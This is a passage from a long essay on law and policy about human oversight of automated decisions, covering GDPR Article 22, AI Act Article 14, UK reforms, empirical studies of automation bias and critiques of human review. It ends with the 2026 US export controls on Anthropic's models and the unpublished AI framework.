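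If that were right, Article 22 would protect her very little. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind an automated decision because it had not made one, and the lender could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The EU Court of Justice called this a gap in legal protection and a risk of circumvention. It held that calculating the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies.

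The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects. This matters a great deal because so few people object.

It is less clear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that departs from the score a third of the time might fall outside the ruling. It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers a council that both calculates a risk score and acts on it, because the Court stressed that three parties were involved. The council at least has the information that the lender lacked. But if its officers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, it would be artificial to treat the score as mere preparation for their decision.

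The test can also count against honest reviewers of an excellent program, because they will rarely have reason to depart from its score. Evidence of how reviewers work should therefore matter more than how often they agree with the program.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain automated decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

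The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty under Article 26 to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not list time explicitly, though "support" could cover it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision. An overseer could watch a dashboard for problems while the system rejects tenants by itself, and the article gives tenants no right to call on that overseer. It also does not cover ordinary rule-based calculators. Like the Act's other main duties for high-risk systems, it will not apply to benefits or credit systems until December 2027.

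### The looser British rules

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, let organisations make significant decisions by machine alone on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

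The British text is clearer than the European one about what counts as a solely automated decision. It is a decision with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. An official who clicks through a queue of cases without considering them would not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful, so the government, one of the largest users of these systems, can change the definition that governs them.

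The larger change is that an English council can now refuse the tenant automatically because of her income, with a human involved only if she asks. Supporters can fairly say that this directs scarce staff to disputed cases, but, like an appeal, it doesn't help people who never ask.

### Changes to Article 22 in Brussels

The EU is debating a milder move in the same direction. The European Commission's original version of the Digital Omnibus would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A business paper published by SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, welcomed replacing the "right not to be subject to" wording with three explicit legal grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

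The change in wording could matter even though the three grounds would be much the same. The SCHUFA ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition started from the word "right", so a company could argue that the new text needs a new interpretation.

Member states were wary. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text had apparently dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again described a right with exceptions, but it loosened the contract exception by allowing an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

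That clarification could matter more than the change of wording. A bank can nearly always employ a loan officer, so on a strict reading automation is rarely necessary for a loan. On the June reading, automation can count as necessary even when a loan officer is available. The clarification would make little difference to a council deciding on benefits, because a council normally needs a statute rather than a contract to authorise automation.

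Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, but that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has one too. The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of early December 2026.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a capable person will notice when the machine is wrong. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested part of that assumption in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a predictive score and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some learned that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

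In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. The second, with 904, had the same result but also showed *selective adherence*, meaning that participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This happened whether the advice came from the expert or the algorithm.

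The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials answering a survey so soon after the scandal may also have been more careful than they would be with a queue of real files. The comparison with a human expert shows only that people do not trust a machine more than the expert, and they may trust both too much.

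*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the first as the second, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those choices.

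In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the system. A reviewer may have all the powers the law requires and still use them to serve her employer.

Strongly biased advice can have a very large effect on human reviewers' decisions. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations, modelled partly on racial bias measured in real AI systems. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

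Article 14 relies partly on awareness, but training did not stop faulty AI advice from misleading doctors in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

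Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

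The staff in Allegheny had heard the caller's account and could consult other records, so they had something to compare the score with. That probably explains much of the difference, and it fits the case of the officer who had only a name, an income and a button. It doesn't explain everything, since the doctors in Pakistan had the full case notes.

People also make the opposite error and overrule a machine that was right. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to underperform it when that was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.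 If the pattern holds, asking an official to second-guess every output will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks, and the case for review will rest increasingly on the facts that only a person can obtain.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what any of these policies require.

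Green also argues that human review policies are worse than useless, because they make flawed systems acceptable. A legislator who doubts a risk score may still approve it because an official will have the last word. The agency can then use a system it could not have defended without human review. When the system fails, the agency can blame the official for missing a mistake she had no realistic chance of seeing, which shifts responsibility down from the people who bought the system to the officials who review its output.

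In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court allowed this partly because judges kept their discretion. Yet the judge could not examine how the score was calculated, and a warning that scores might be unreliable was not enough to identify which ones were.

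Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed human review works. The public could then examine the agency's justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Green's proposal puts the burden in the right place, but some agencies would treat it as a formality. The officials behind Robodebt left income averaging out of the papers they gave to ministers, and they might have been equally selective about evidence on human review. The proposal therefore needs someone outside the agency who can test the agency's claims.

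### Better review

One reply to Green is that most of the failures come from bad design. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting a machine's advice, such as having them reach their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy staff would try to bypass them.

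The council could hide the program's recommendation until the officer has recorded his own view of the tenant's income. It could also ask him for a one-sentence reason whether or not he agrees with the program, so that neither choice is easier. Because such reviews are slow, the council would probably have to reserve them for refusals, or for a sample of cases, and let the program approve the rest.

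This only partly answers Green, because an agency still has to show that the new design works. But he asks for that evidence, so the two positions are more similar than they first appear.

### Review of the whole system

Reviewers cannot detect some errors by looking at one case at a time. Suppose a lender's program approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of equally qualified women. An employee who reviews ten applications from each group will typically see six men and five women approved, a gap too small to arouse suspicion. The disparity becomes clear to someone who reviews 5,000 from each group and sees about 3,000 men and 2,500 women approved. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were poorly placed to detect discrimination for much the same reason. The fair-AI experts the researchers consulted also wanted a wider approach than individual oversight.

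The officer needs the power to change one result, while the people who examine the whole system need the power to see everyone's results, run test cases and suspend the program. They can't replace the officer, because a table of approval rates wouldn't show them that the tenant's £400 was a loan.

### Human attention without a human decision

Coglianese, in the collection edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, questions whether people should want a human decision. He cites a study of one office of the US Social Security Administration, where the share of disability claims that judges granted ranged from less than 10 per cent to over 90 per cent, so a claimant's result could depend heavily on which judge got the file. If a program can be more accurate and less biased, a right to a human decision would preserve these flaws for the sake of human contact.

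Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy instead. Software would take over routine work, and officials would use the time to listen to people and help them. One study found that US federal employees spend only about 2 per cent of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies. Coglianese notes that the *Mathews* test leaves out listening and concern almost entirely, and suggests that courts could ask which interests are important enough to require human help alongside an automated process.

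His proposal takes seriously that a person can accept losing more easily if someone has heard her out, which the experiments don't measure. An official who is good at listening may be poor at estimating risk. But an agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the posts that automation frees, and a court order to show empathy would be hard to enforce.

An officer can also learn things by listening. If he phones the tenant before the refusal goes out, she may mention her brother, which gives him information the program didn't have. He then needs to be able to correct the income figure and stop the letter, though not to recalculate her benefit or override the program's arithmetic. Without those powers, he can offer her sympathy but can't act on what she told him.

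## Who controls the systems

An officer can correct the tenant's income figure only because someone set up the program to allow it. Whoever administers the program could remove that option from every officer's screen overnight. The council may not hold this power if a company runs the software on its own servers and can alter it or switch it off. The security of a reviewer's powers therefore depends on how well the law can constrain the people who control the system.

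### Algorithmic rule by law

Nathalie Smuha is concerned with governments that hold this kind of control. Her argument, as summarised by Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, can be set out in five steps:

1. To automate a law, someone has to translate its text into code, which means choosing between possible readings.
2. A few designers make those choices centrally and in advance. Officials who used to fit the general rule to the person in front of them lose much of their discretion.
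3. A change to the code then reaches everyone almost at once, and hardly anyone may notice it.
4. Because outsiders can't easily see how the system works, courts and parliaments find it harder to check the executive.
5. The system outlasts the government that built it. A later government with illiberal aims can use it while claiming only to apply the law efficiently.

Smuha calls this threat *algorithmic rule by law* and describes the designers' power within it as a "rule of coders". She stresses that it is a worst case and that many uses of software will not lead to it. It can come about through carelessness, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or on purpose. Her examples of deliberate use are the US Department of Government Efficiency, which relied on algorithms to end research grants related to equity and diversity, and Hungary's plan to use facial recognition against people attending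 Pride marches.

Some arithmetic shows why it matters how many people have to carry out a change. Suppose a minister wants benefits offices to count every loan as income, contrary to the statute, and to keep quiet about it. If 500 officers have to follow the instruction, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

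If three programmers can make the same change, the chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. The figure for officers is too high because officers in the same building don't decide independently, but the gap is large enough to remain under much rougher assumptions.

Smuha's examples support her argument unevenly. In the Dutch case, the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the statute, and she accepts that the software only scaled up a policy that was already too rigid. Robodebt supports her argument better because officers had checked each file before the online system replaced them. But some officers had also applied the unlawful averaging by hand, so a large staff is a less reliable check than its size suggests.

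In Hungary, a huge crowd attended the march in June 2025, and the police later announced that they would not take action against those who took part. Even when cameras can identify a hundred thousand people, a government still has to decide to fine them. None of the three examples clearly shows a new government turning an inherited system against the people it was built to serve. That part of the argument is a prediction, but a reasonable one, since nothing in a benefits program prevents it.

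### Whether central code is easier to correct

A good reply to Smuha is that a single edit that can wrong everyone can also be corrected for everyone with another edit, whereas nobody can retrain 500 officers overnight. An auditor can run a program on a thousand invented tenants and get exact answers, and can use a record of past edits to see who changed what. Nobody could have tested the American disability judges this way, even though their decisions varied widely.

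Amsterdam's experience shows this working. The city built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and tested it for bias more closely than most authorities have ever tested their own staff. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. When the city tried the adjusted model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against women and Dutch nationals instead, and the city abandoned the project.

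Amsterdam wanted to know how its central system worked, but officials at the Australian department that ran Robodebt, which was also a central system, misled the Ombudsman who came to inspect it. Central code is easier to audit for those who have access, but it is also easier for a department to hide from outsiders. One remedy would be to require the department to lodge a copy of each new version with a court or an ombudsman before using it. A few programmers could still change the code for a minister, but there would be evidence of the change outside the department.

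Smuha would probably welcome this, because she also wants oversight before a system is used and throughout its life. In her 2024 book, she also argues that the public should have a say in what governments automate, with limits that protect minorities from the majority. She calls for enforcement by public bodies as well as individuals, lawsuits in the public interest, and room for officials to question the systems they use.

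In her view, EU law falls well short of this. The EU can suspend a member state's voting rights, withhold its funds or take it to court, but only after the damage is done. The AI Act requires checks beforehand, but it imposes largely the same duties on companies and public authorities and does not address the particular danger of a state automating its own laws. She thinks it also seems to stop member states from adding stronger protections. This may be too pessimistic, since the Italian and French limits on administrative algorithms come from national public law, which the Act probably leaves in place. It is harder to answer her objection that the EU is helping to pay for the infrastructure whose misuse its laws do not adequately prevent.

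### Private owners

Voters can remove a government that misuses its software, but not the company that supplies software to a council. Traditional accounts of the rule of law are about public power, so they barely cover such companies.

On the legal philosopher Gerald Postema's broader account, power is arbitrary when its holder can use it unilaterally and answers to no one, even if the holder is reasonable and entirely predictable. Power can be arbitrary even if it is never used. Suppose the supplier's contract lets it withdraw the benefits program at 30 days' notice. It has never done so, but the council's managers hesitate to complain about errors because they fear it might. On Postema's account, that dependence is already a matter for the rule of law.

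Lisa Austin, a Canadian legal scholar, accepts most of this but thinks Postema concentrates too much on the individuals who hold power. Postema discusses the scene in *The Grapes of Wrath* in which men sent to evict farmers blame "the bank", and he insists that the people who act for a bank must answer for what they do. Austin replies that the law also makes the bank itself answer, by treating it as a legal person. As well as restraining whoever holds power, legislatures can therefore design the structures through which people hold it, for example by setting up a public trust to decide how companies may use data about a city's residents.

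Austin sees a loss in companies similar to the one Smuha sees in government. When a bank acts through hundreds of employees, a clerk whose conscience objects can bend a rule for a customer, refuse an order or go to the press. Automation leaves fewer people able to do this. In her policing example, detectives who ask a whole street whether anyone saw a suspect depend on many people's trust. When they ask a telecoms company who was using an internet address, that company alone decides whether to answer, and nobody else sees the request. Canada's Supreme Court has required a warrant for such requests. Austin points out that this replaces the neighbours' informal check with a judge's formal one, which judges will find harder to carry out as police data becomes more complex.

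She thinks regulators will need their own software to enforce the law on data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data through another developer's app. The contracts had already forbidden the misuse, but nobody had checked whether they were being followed. American regulators then ordered Facebook to monitor outside apps with audits and automated scans. But the order left Facebook supervising the trade in its users' data, which the users still could not see.

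### Digital constitutionalism

*Digital constitutionalism* is a movement among legal scholars, strongest in Europe, to bind private digital power by constitutional values. Its supporters argue that a platform that writes the rules for a billion people's speech should respect rights and due process much as a state does. They count data protection law and Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions, as steps in this direction. Giovanni De Gregorio, a leading supporter, presents the movement as a middle way between leaving technology to the market and leaving it to sovereign states.

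Terzis, in *Against digital constitutionalism*, argues that the movement mistakes users for citizens. Citizens can, in principle, bargain over the terms on which they live together, while users can only accept a platform's terms or leave. Terzis thinks better legislation will not remove this imbalance because it is the core of the business, which makes its money from the data users supply. He observes that people can debate how best to moderate content, but not whether social media should be funded by advertising at all. They can argue about the wording of a cookie banner, but they have no say in how companies design the product.

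He also denies that digital companies are a new kind of power. Corporations have grown alongside states since at least the nineteenth century, and lawyers have struggled for decades to hold multinationals responsible for human rights abuses. The platforms also developed within existing law, though talk of bringing law to the digital world implies otherwise. They rely on contract law to impose their terms and on company law to exist at all.

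Terzis is persuasive about the limits of the debate, but a user whose account a platform has closed still benefits from being given reasons and a chance to appeal, whether or not she resembles a citizen. The more serious danger, a criticism he takes from the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, is that such procedures make platforms' power look legitimate and so protect it from larger reforms. His point that law helped create this power can also support a more hopeful conclusion than his own, that legislatures can attach conditions to the legal forms they supplied and platforms depend on.

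### Registers, audits, contracts and standards

Governments already have several more modest ways to control these systems. An *algorithm register* is a public list of the systems an authority uses, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. A register can help people find others affected by the same program, but it contains only what departments enter. The British government made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, and in January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their high-risk systems, but entries for policing and migration will be closed to the public.

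An audit goes further, because someone tests what the system does, but a duty to audit seems to achieve little unless someone looks for those who ignore it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit results for 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. In 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

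Public bodies can also use the contract to secure control over a system when they buy it. The Houston school district could not check its teachers' scores because the supplier kept the code secret. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered only about 720 requests a year for the detailed Horizon audit data that sub-postmasters needed as evidence, and the Post Office had to pay for any further requests. Amsterdam has drafted standard clauses that require suppliers to explain their systems and allow audits, and a group supported by the European Commission has adapted them for use across the EU. There is little public evidence of how often authorities use such clauses or whether they learn more as a result. Small councils may lack the bargaining power to insist on them.

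Technical standards may end up mattering most. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate or what kind of oversight. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to supply the details. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. For most systems listed in Annex III, the company assesses its own compliance. Committees of technical experts, many of them from industry, may therefore decide what the council's overseer must be able to do.

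People usually have to pay to read these standards, which is hard to reconcile with Fuller's requirement that law be public. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy safety, the EU Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The bodies writing the AI standards missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. It is therefore still unknown how the AI standards will affect the way people are treated.

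### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026 the US government tried to control AI developers more directly. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. Just Security explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers, and the government then gets access to a covered model for 30 days. The scheme is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

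Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. An English council that used Fable 5 to draft its letters would have lost access before the next morning, and neither the council nor an English court could have changed the US government's order.

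*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models.

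The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. It has used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is doubtful that they can apply to a model that runs on its owner's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Users also receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

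The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay answers that the rules on sharing with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more willing to see a plausible legal basis, at least for the model's weights and perhaps for dangerous outputs. But he too calls the letter "standardless" and notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

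In late June the government let some companies use Anthropic's most advanced model again, and officials controlled which ones got access, according to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The department withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to add safeguards. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI got the government's go-ahead for a general release in early July.

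### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and then declined to publish it. *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor) reports that officials told a handful of technology firms of the decision at a meeting. Companies that were not there worried that they knew too little about the review to sensibly volunteer for it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

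Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains the campaign group's lawsuit to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce the key documents.

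Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 records covered by the government's letter of 30 October. They total 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long, and another 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials pointed to a draft executive order from May as the scheme's legal authority and withheld that too, as privileged advice.

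Officials withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers classified information. In August, however, The Next Web had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Either that report was wrong or someone classified the framework later. The public also has less information from the government's own tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect.

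### Whether unpublished control satisfies the rule of law

The table compares the June letter and the August framework with what the rule of law normally requires.

| Requirement | The letter to Anthropic | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| A public rule | Confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later | Withheld in full |
| A general rule | Two named models from one company | The public does not know which models it covers |
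| Fair warning | About 90 minutes | Only the companies that officials briefed can plan for it |
| A basis in law | A named statute and regulation, whose reach lawyers dispute | Officials withheld the record on legal authority |
| Review by a court | A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended | A company that agrees has no order to challenge |

The government has a serious case for some secrecy. If it published the test for dangerous hacking ability, a developer could train a model to fail it. The Dutch government had the same worry about SyRI's indicators. A dangerous model might also do harm while officials consulted on a rule. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

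These reasons apply to the benchmark and the timing of an emergency order, but not to who decides, under what power, on what kind of evidence and for how long, or how a company can object. The government could publish all of that and keep the test classified. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, as calling final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records". Secrecy about legal authority is especially hard to defend, because nobody can tell whether officials have stayed within a power they will not identify.

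Singling out one company raises a different problem. The Cato Institute argues that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many more models, because other companies' models had similar hacking abilities. A general rule would have forced officials to restrict those models too or explain why they were treated differently. Without such a rule, courts and competitors can't easily tell whether officials are acting for safety or out of a grudge against the company.

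That suspicion had some basis. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in late August a federal judge in California found the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism. The ruling was not about the export controls, so it does not show that they were retaliation too. But the US government can still lose in court over its treatment of an AI company, which is a good reason not to describe the whole affair as rule by law.

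Anthropic could bring that case because the department had made a formal decision about it. OpenAI agreed to an informal request, two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. A customer left off the list of trusted partners may not know the list exists. The Center for American Progress imagines a government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but under the present arrangements the excluded party might never find out. An informal request can damage the rule of law more than an order, even when the request is sensible, because there is no formal decision for anyone to contest.

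Control on these terms does not satisfy the rule of law, even if officials judge the models well. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided the law guarded against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". They may well disagree about how strict the standards should be, but a published statute would let them debate those standards in public and give companies a rule to hold the government to.
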